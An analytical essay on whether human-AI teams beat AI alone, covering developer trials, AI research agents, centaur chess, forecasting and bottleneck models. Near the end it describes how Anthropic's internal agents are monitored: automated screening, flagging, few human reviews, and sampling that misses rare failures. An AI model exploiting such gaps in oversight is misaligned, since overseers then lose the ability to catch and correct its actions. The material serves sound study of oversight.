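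Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, including some specific to the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects well. A beginner on a small project might well have saved time. The trial tested augmentation in speed, and the result was negative. It couldn't test synergy because it had no AI-alone arm, though few developers in early 2025 would have let an AI make unsupervised changes to such projects.

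METR repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers also held back some tasks for that reason.

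Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and doesn't change the time she needs for the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves her 25% overall. But if she leaves the tasks AI speeds up out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without it, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made this selection worse. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

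METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in 2025. That is plausible, and developers' refusals to work without AI support it, but the first trial showed that developers can misjudge their own speed. As people become unwilling to work without AI, researchers lose the unaided group they need to measure augmentation. It is becoming easier to compare people using AI with AI alone, because agents can now finish many tasks by themselves.

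### Agents that ran the experiments

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI alone on longer, vaguer work. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

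For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference, with $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the papers as reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' engineering was impressive. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and typeset their papers. They overcame every technical obstacle they met except one bug in the software that ran them. Eleven of the study's co-authors had predicted beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, and nine expected them to.

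The agents' first ideas were also good, and the original authors recognised them as similar to their own early approaches. The trouble began when those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of small tests and never tried another, though about 110 hours remained before the original deadline. It wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could work, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called "a huge leap".

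More criticism from AI wouldn't have helped much. A separate AI reviewer never recommended accepting the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it mixed the fatal ones with many small ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

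To check whether the model or its software had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The new agent used real data, whereas the first had mostly made up the changes it tested. But it spent most of its credit trying out ideas before it scaled one up, and its experiments were still too small to be convincing. It ran out of money after just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

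Other AI-written papers have done better with ordinary reviewers. AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana, got one of three papers past the reviewers of a conference workshop. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a major language-technology conference, though people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons for caution about such successes. Developers can submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted, and when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

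The study's own design also has weaknesses. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the research question themselves. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. Developers have since released stronger models. The results are still good evidence about where agents fell short in mid-2026, because the graders' objections were specific and a second model failed in much the same way.

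### What the people supplied

In that experiment, people chose the question and the budget before the agents started and judged the papers after the agents finished. People intervened three times while the agents worked, to fix the software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but none of this steered the research. The experiment therefore compared a nearly unaided machine with the standard that human researchers set for each other, and did not test augmentation or synergy.

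A hybrid might have done much better. It took people who had spent months on the question to recognize which objection mattered, but they could have told the agent "Drop this and test it on real data" in seconds. To measure how much such advice helps, researchers could repeat the experiment with the original authors giving the agent ten minutes of guidance a day, and compare the results with those of the agent alone and the authors alone.

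People still give agents a lot of help in practice. According to OpenAI's account of its own research in September 2026, over half of its successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The company measured this itself, and the figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help. It also doesn't show how much each intervention mattered, since restoring a lost password could count the same as pointing out that the whole approach is wrong.

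King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists areas where human scientists are still better than AI, including physical grounding, unwritten laboratory skills, social intelligence, moral responsibility and the ability to pick out questions that are important and not merely solvable. The list is an expert's assessment rather than a measurement, and its items don't all support hybrids equally. Moral responsibility, like legal standing, may be a reason to keep a person involved even if that doesn't improve the results, and a person can choose an important question and then leave a purely artificial system to answer it.

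The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that judging importance also matters during the work. A researcher has to keep deciding whether a result is worth pursuing, which criticisms are fatal and when to give up on an idea. If people remain better at these decisions, a hybrid can do research that a machine alone can't, even when the machine writes all the code and runs all the experiments.

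### Why the results differ between fields

Machines get furthest on their own when they receive a clear signal that they have made a mistake. The research agents used error messages from crashed programs to repair nearly everything that broke, but they had no comparable signal when an experiment was too small to be convincing. King describes an earlier success called Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran the experiments itself. Adam represented the competing hypotheses in formal logic and used its results to update the probability of each.

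Easy checking may also help a hybrid, as the experiments with feedback suggested, but a machine that can correct its own mistakes leaves fewer for the person to find.

Knowledge that only the person has also matters. In the trials with written cases, the doctor and the AI worked from the same text, and the AI scored higher without the doctor. The open-source developers had years of knowledge about their projects, much of it probably not written down where the AI could read it, and they worked faster without the AI. This advantage may shrink as developers write more of that knowledge down for their agents, or as agents get better at inferring it from a project's history.

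As the knee scans showed, when a person and an AI make different mistakes, combining their answers helps only if the person who decides can tell which answer is right. Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but trusting it more doesn't always help. Sánchez cites experiments in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced doctors' accuracy and misled even doctors trained to use AI.

Doctors made the final decision in both chatbot trials, and the combination of doctor and AI did no better than the AI alone. In the pooled diagnoses, where a formula produced the final answer, the mixed groups beat the machines. Zöller and colleagues could set sensible weights for each source because they had hundreds of cases with known answers. A scientist working on a new question has no such record and has to decide how far to trust the AI before anyone knows the answer.

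## How long people go on adding something after machines catch up

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that had already overtaken them. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million moves per second. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that contests between people and machines were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the machines were too weak before then and too strong afterwards.

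### Advanced Chess and two amateurs

In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each had a PC running chess software beside the board, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The software apparently helped Topalov more, though six games are too few to be sure. Neither man played against a computer on its own, so the match didn't test whether a player with a computer was stronger than the computer alone.

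In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Machines could also enter alone, which allowed a rough comparison with human-machine teams. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, went out before the quarter-finals. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that in the final they beat Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster working with a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5.

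The amateurs described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and usually picked three or fewer candidates for each move, either from their own experience or because the engines (chess programs) agreed on them. They each explored different lines, then compared the promising ones on two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had also studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. In the game that decided the final, they used an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of online games. Later in that game, they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked highest and moved their queen instead, to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square.

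Kasparov concluded that a good way of using machines had let weak players beat strong computers, as well as grandmasters who used their machines less well. This fits the clinical experiments, in which skill at the task and skill at judging the machine's advice were separate. But one tournament is weak evidence for a general rule. Three of the four games in the final were draws, and the amateurs were probably losing at one point in an earlier match.

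### Engines that needed less help

Later events gave machines without people a better record.

| Year | Event | How machines playing alone did |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | First freestyle tournament in the series | Both Hydra machines out before the quarter-finals |
| 2006 | Second tournament | The engine Rybka third |
| 2007 | Sixth tournament, main stage | A 32-processor machine first |
| 2014 | Freestyle Battle, after 18 of 29 rounds | Behind teams of people and engines, 42.5 to 53.5 |
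| 2017 | Ultimate Challenge | An engine first, the best team third |

The 2006 result is a useful comparison because Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, entered as a team with his engine and came second, one place above Rybka alone. Arno Nickel, a correspondence-chess grandmaster, reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the organisers then planned to allow more time for each game so that people could play a more constructive role. At the following year's event, a machine playing alone led the field of 112 going into the final, as Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

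Tournament places depend partly on luck, so *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves. It uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers in other events. When the performances were ranked by how often they matched the move Stockfish rated best, freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places. But their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors. By that measure, people were adding little even in the years when human-machine teams were winning.

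The 2014 event allows a more direct comparison. Before each round, the 30 entrants chose whether to play as a "centaur", a person using engines, or to let an engine play alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 55.7%. But they played white, and so moved first, in 54 of the games. Weighting both colours equally lowers the score to about 54.4%, a lead of roughly 30 chess rating points. With so few games, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the true lead could have been zero.

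Twenty of the 24 wins came with White, and Nickel thought the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening. The advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. Some of the lead may also have come from hardware, since a centaur could use several computers. Against a private engine running on very powerful machines, centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22.

Nickel lists what a person could still do during a game: decide how long to run an engine, compare several engines, and choose between moves the engines rated equally. People also made mistakes in these tasks. One player trusted engines that rated two moves about equal, and picked the one that led to a drawn endgame. The other move would have won through a rook sacrifice whose benefit came about ten moves later. In a test afterwards, Stockfish found the win in three minutes, less time than the player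 had spent on his move.

Intagrand, a team led by Anson Williams of England, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, a competitor writing as Ozymandia warned that missed games, outright mistakes and rounds left to an engine had all affected the standings.

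In December 2017 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, drew the conclusion stated in its title. The same blog's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) argued that the person's main job in a centaur had usually been to decide which engine to believe when the engines disagreed. That choice matters again because modern engines work on different principles, but a program now makes it.

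### Where people have days for each move

If people can still improve on an engine in any form of chess, it should be correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move and the international federation allows engines.

The 32nd world championship in correspondence chess ran from 2020 to 2022. According to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of its 136 games were draws. One player lost 13 of the other 17. Without that player's games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97%. In 1968, the winner scored 14 points out of 16, according to ChessBase's *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*.

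Jon Edwards won the title on tie-breaks with two wins and 14 draws. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) denied that the best computers had simply won. He wrote that his new moves and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thought engines were still weak at long-term planning when the pawns were locked in place.

Edwards was gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), where he reported that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. He also described a championship game in which he had a four-step plan to break down his opponent's position. Three of the steps were to make the opponent push one pawn forward three squares, one at a time. The first square took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the second too, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and chess rules let a player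 claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. Edwards may well have seen further ahead than the engines, but he couldn't win the game that way.

ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* is more hopeful, claiming that centaurs find ideas that don't appear in any commercial engine and that AlphaZero would have struggled to win even one game against such a team. Even if that is right, a centaur that rarely loses to a machine may still be unable to beat it.

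People may still add something despite the draws. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most strong players believe, an engine that hardly ever errs leaves almost no room for improvement, so a person's good ideas rarely change the result. The championship also had no engine playing alone. To find out whether Edwards was adding anything, organisers would have to enter an engine with days to think and no human help.

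### Dating the human advantage in chess

Computers were clearly useful to top chess players by 1998. Teams of humans and computers could still beat the strongest machines in 2005, and they may have kept a small lead in 2014. An engine won outright in 2017. The advantage of adding a human probably ended between 2006 and 2017 at these time controls, and it may have lasted longer in correspondence chess.

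Human help continued to improve machines' chess play for at least eight years after Deep Blue's win in 1997, and perhaps for nearly twenty. In 2017 Kasparov thought that a team with the right operator could still outperform the best computers, but he had no recent tournament result like the one from 2005 to support this.

Chess may be a poor guide to how long human-machine teams keep their advantage in other fields. A chess engine can play millions of games against itself and get the result of each immediately. Most intellectual work gives slower and less reliable feedback. On the other hand, developers now improve general-purpose models at many tasks together, whereas chess programmers spent decades on one game.

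### The period of human advantage in any task

For any task, the period of human advantage opens when an AI becomes useful to a person doing the task. It closes when the person no longer corrects the AI's mistakes more often than they spoil its right answers. A simple model shows what determines its length. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, f the share of those mistakes that the person puts right, and s the share of the AI's right answers that the person spoils. The person's net contribution is

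f × e − s × (1 − e)

which is positive only while

e > s / (f + s)

Suppose an AI starts with 20% of cases wrong and halves its error rate every year, while its human partner fixes 30% of its mistakes and spoils 1% of its right answers. The person stops improving the combined results when the AI's error rate falls to about 3.2%, after roughly two years and seven months. If the person spoils only 0.1% of right answers, they keep improving the results for almost six years.

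A person who fixes all of an AI's mistakes, instead of 30%, remains useful for only about 20 months longer, and no further improvement of that kind is possible. People who want to stay useful beside a fast-improving AI therefore have more to gain from not interfering when it is right.

In the model, f and s are constant, but people may get worse at the task as they rely on the AI. Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Margondai and colleagues, studied 19 experienced endoscopists in clinics that had introduced AI. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. But the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of skill did not fall significantly. In reviews of calculator use in classrooms, by contrast, students who used calculators became better at solving problems.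 If AI does erode skill, the period of human advantage could end earlier, even if the machine does not improve.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting has entered this period, but nobody has shown whether the period has ended. In a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. Those who had a strong assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. An assistant designed to be overconfident helped about as much as one designed to give good advice, so part of the benefit may have come from the conversation itself. Because the main comparison was between groups of people with different assistants, it is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy.

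In 2026 an AI won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, forecasting contests that people also enter. The standings don't show whether another entrant could have improved the AI's forecasts by adjusting them. Because forecasts are numbers, averaging a person's with the AI's may help even if letting the person overrule the AI doesn't.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These experiments also compared AI with people rather than testing the two together. A canvasser who used the same AI to prepare, or an AI that could hand hesitant donors over to a person, might do better or worse than the AI alone. Researchers could test this cheaply by adding a third group to the same experiment.

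### What mathematicians still do

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI systems came to need less human help within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points within the students' time limit. It worked in ordinary language, so it didn't need the translators. Margondai and colleagues cite this as one of the better-documented cases because the problems were new and contest officials certified the score.

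Research mathematics leaves more for people to do. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, so somebody still has to read them. Even when a computer has checked a proof, a mathematician may need to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the title, and to decide which results matter.

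People would do this work mostly after the machine has finished, much as the graders did in the experiment with research agents. Their work makes the results more useful, but the system becomes a hybrid only if their judgements affect what the machine does next. No experiment has compared mathematicians working with a 2026 system against the same system working alone, so nobody knows how large the human advantage in mathematics still is.

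### From single tasks to general capability

An AI that is far ahead in chess and persuasion could still lack general capability. Much depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all intellectual tasks." Suppose intellectual work divides into 100 kinds, and by some year AI has a 95% chance of having reached human level in each. If the kinds are independent, there is only a 0.6% chance that it has reached human level in all 100, but a 62% chance that it has done so in at least 95. The kinds aren't independent, since one better model usually improves at many of them, so the chance for all 100 is higher than 0.6%.

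A machine can reach human level while people still have something to add. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion eight years before two amateurs with PCs outplayed stronger machines. The same could happen with general capability. The purely artificial route reaches it when AI alone matches people at nearly everything, even if a good human partner could still improve many of its answers. Evidence that people remain useful therefore does not show that AI alone falls short of general capability.

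### How far AI has got alone

METR, which ran the trials with software developers, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026 METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. The tasks are mostly in software and research engineering, as Margondai and colleagues point out, so even a reliable figure would cover only part of intellectual work.

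A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which success decays exponentially with the length of the task. In the simplest version, every hour of work carries the same risk of failure, and for a model with a 16-hour horizon

chance of success = 0.5^(hours / 16)

Such a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. (Margondai and colleagues give a slightly shorter horizon at 80%, about a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a third.)

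A person could make a large difference here by checking the AI's work along the way. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, which works out to 84% for each four-hour piece. If a person checks every piece, spots every failure and has the AI redo the failed piece once, the chance of success rises to 97.5% per piece and 90% for the whole task. A second AI that spotted the same failures would raise it just as much, so the human advantage in reliability lasts only as long as people notice failures that a second AI would miss. Evidence from the research agents described earlier suggests that people still caught such failures in mid-2026, since an AI reviewer could list the flaws in a paper but couldn't tell which were fatal.

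AI scores on tests of unfamiliar problems have risen quickly too. Margondai and colleagues treat handling novelty as a lasting human strength, and cite ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which AI scored below 5% when the test came out in 2025. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5% when that test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness, the software that passes information to the model and records what it does. The same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

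Only the 62.7% score is directly comparable with other models' scores. The higher score came from changing the software around the model, which closed nearly all of the remaining gap without a person taking part. ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and solving unfamiliar puzzles is not the same as working out how to do an unfamiliar job.

### Will the remaining gaps close one by one?

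Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning for other fields and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to come under stress within a decade. Results on individual tests support him. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model 39%, but within roughly a year models had passed the experts. Margondai and colleagues find that models have repeatedly taken one to two years to overtake people on such tests, and that people have not regained the lead. The record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant took about five and a half years to double, so at recent rates better brain-computer connections would come too late to help in most of these fields.

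Yet Margondai and colleagues also argue that people keep advantages in long projects, in knowing when they are wrong, in learning from few examples and in physical work. Language models have tended to state 80 to 100% confidence whether or not they were right, which makes it harder to know when to rely on them. Much of the evidence for these advantages comes from models that are now one to three years old, and Margondai and colleagues accept that the human lead has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. People's lead seems safest for now in physical work, since robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. But housework isn't an intellectual task, and a machine could have general capability without being able to do it.

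Tacit knowledge and the choice of goals are harder to test. King observes that people normally give a predictive model its problem, its data and its measure of success. He considers it an open question how a machine could invent concepts that its designers never specified. A benchmark with fixed answers cannot score a scientist's realisation that everyone has been measuring the wrong thing, so how fast machines improve on benchmarks is weak evidence about when people will lose this advantage.

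King doesn't expect people to go on adding something forever. He compares science to chess and Go because it is abstract and its problems are limited in scope, and adds that nature, unlike a business rival, doesn't try to deceive the investigator. The Nobel Turing Challenge aims for AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and he thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

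## The person as the slow step

A person who improves a machine's answers may also slow the work so much that the improvement isn't worth the wait. The delay depends mainly on how much of the work the person still does.

### Amdahl's law for a hybrid

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the remaining part allows. The same arithmetic applies to hybrids. Suppose a person who used to do a whole job keeps a share h of it, and a machine does the rest s times faster. If they take turns, the job speeds up by a factor of

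1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share left with the person | Machine 100 times faster | Machine 200 times faster | No limit on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| None | 100 | 200 | no limit |

Suppose a hybrid leaves 10% of the work to a person. When the machine's speed doubles from 100 to 200 times the person's, the hybrid gets only 4% faster, while a machine working alone gets twice as fast. The hybrid gains so little because the person's share already takes up 92% of the time at the lower speed.

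Someone with many jobs can do better than taking turns with the AI, because she can check one job while copies of the AI work on others. If a ten-hour job now needs one hour of her attention, she can finish ten times as many jobs as before, even if each copy is fairly slow. Her speedup is still limited to 1/h, because she runs out of hours. A company with enough chips can start another thousand copies of a model in an afternoon, but training another thousand radiologists would take about ten years.

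Costs follow the same pattern. Suppose the person earns $100 an hour, the AI's part of the ten-hour job costs $5, and the AI could do the whole job for $6. The job costs $1,000 without AI, $105 with the hybrid and $6 with the AI alone. If the price of AI then halves, the hybrid's cost falls by only $2.50.

### Code that people no longer read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit for review before they go into the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of this growth may have had other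 causes, and the paper's main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

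The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So people did hardly any more careful reviewing than before, and the company kept up by having AI review more. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

Amdahl's limit assumes that h stays fixed, but this company reduced it. It's unclear whether quality suffered. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, but that measure misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry, since the company was keen on AI and didn't limit its use.

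Public software projects show a similar drop in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and this share stayed steady. For "fleet operators", contributors with signs of heavy automation, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors got fewer reviews even before coding agents were in use, so AI can explain the fall but not the lower starting rate. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without an explicit review.

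### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code becomes software that people can use. It compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

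| What they counted | Level after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Developers published more new apps from mid-2025 in most of the four app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. Either the extra apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet.

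Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks in the later stages, and summarise it as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all, and higher numbers mean that it can do so more easily. Let A be the AI's contribution and H the person's, both starting at 1. If they have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

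output = [½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

Doubling A, the AI's contribution, raises output by 21%, while making it infinite raises output by only 26%. After the first doubling, further increases in A add little unless the person also speeds up or gives up some of the work.

The estimate describes software from when people still did most of the reviewing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also represents this relationship with a single fixed number, but according to its documentation, the real relationship is probably more complex and will change over time. An AI that learned to review code reliably would remove the bottleneck.

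Code output alone isn't enough to tell how severe the bottleneck is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that an eightfold increase could mean either that AI made coding at least 23 times faster while extra code was worth little, or that AI helped less while extra code was worth a lot. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

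### When every step has to go right

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a theory of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory's simplest form, a product is good only if every step goes right, so the chance of success is the chances for each step multiplied together.

Suppose an AI does nine steps of a project and a person does the tenth.

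| Each AI step goes right | Project succeeds if the person is right 80% of the time | If the person is right 90% of the time | Value of the better person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 35% | 4 points |
| 99% | 73% | 82% | 9 points |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

As the AI improves, a more careful person becomes more valuable, but the person's reliability also becomes the limit. Similar reasoning applies to quantity in weak-link models. If a car needs four wheels and an engine, a factory that can make wheels for free can still sell only as many cars as it has engines.

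For a while, this is good news for someone whose job is the last human step. It also gives the employer a growing reason to automate that step, because nothing else slows the project as much.

An employer may even automate a step that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. Suppose an AI does the first and third steps of a job, a person does the second in eight minutes, and the person needs five minutes to check the AI's work each time it hands over. The job then takes 18 minutes of human time. If the AI does all three steps, the person checks only once, and even with another five minutes to repair the second step, the job takes ten minutes of human time. The economists found that real work fits this pattern, since AI is more likely to carry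 out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

This is a problem for the hybrid route in particular. A person can still be better than the AI at part of the work but slow it down so much that including them isn't worthwhile.

Some economists expect some of the work to stay with people permanently. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a growth model in which people keep doing an essential task if replacing them would need more computing power than will ever exist. But the result concerns physical tasks, which general capability doesn't include. The limit would matter for intellectual work only if the AI needed enormous computing power to match a person.

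### How small can the human share get?

The best reply to the argument from Amdahl's law is that h, the person's share of the work, may become tiny. Someone who sets a goal and looks at a few results could direct a vast amount of work.

Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The first case needs an h of at most 1% by the formula, or 24 minutes of human attention for what used to be a 40-hour week of work. The second needs an h of at most 0.1%, or 2.4 minutes. Anthropic also describes direction-setting, which it expects people to keep for now, as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people keep all of it and do it no faster than before, a company can do at most 11 to 100 times as much work with the same number of people. A company of 100 could do the work of 100,000 only by handing most of the direction-setting to AI as well.

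Sampling can reduce h much further. If 1% of a machine's outputs are faulty, a person who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. This is true whether there are ten thousand outputs or ten million, so the share the person has to check falls as the volume grows.

If a person corrects a sample of 300 outputs out of ten million, nearly all the faults remain. The person makes a real difference only by acting on what they find in the sample, for example by changing the machine's instructions or stopping it. Sampling is also bad at catching rare disasters. If one output in a million is faulty, a sample of 300 will miss the problem 9,997 times out of 10,000.

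Human supervision of some AI agents is already thin. According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screened more than a billion of their decisions that month before the agents could carry them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases.

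That is one case a week for every 600 agents. If each case took an hour to examine, people would spend one hour checking for about every 100,000 hours the agents worked. This covers only monitoring for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic's engineers also direct their agents and review their work, so the full human share is much larger.

In the same month, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. By the company's definition, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, this means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced h, but not to zero. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without any human involvement, and over half of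 OpenAI's successful longer research tasks also needed human intervention.

AI can also help people judge its work faster. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models argued opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge who lacked some of the information. The debate raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 88%, but the benefit was smaller or absent in other settings.

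A short instruction may also take a long time to prepare. The graders of the research agents' papers gave advice that drew on months of their own work. If people stop doing the research and only supervise it, somebody will still have to spend that time, or the advice will get worse.

### Delays that affect both routes

Some of the remaining work is slow for machines too. Anthropic gives the example of learning what a drug does over decades of use. Let w be the share of a job that involves this kind of waiting. With an infinitely fast machine, the hybrid speeds the job up by a factor of 1/(h + w), and AI alone speeds it up by a factor of 1/w.

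If w is 20%, AI alone makes the job five times faster. A hybrid with an h of 10% makes it 3.3 times faster, and one with an h of 1% makes it 4.8 times faster. So a small human share reduces the speedup very little in fields with long unavoidable waits, such as clinical research, and reduces it most in fields where a machine can do everything at once, such as checking software for errors.

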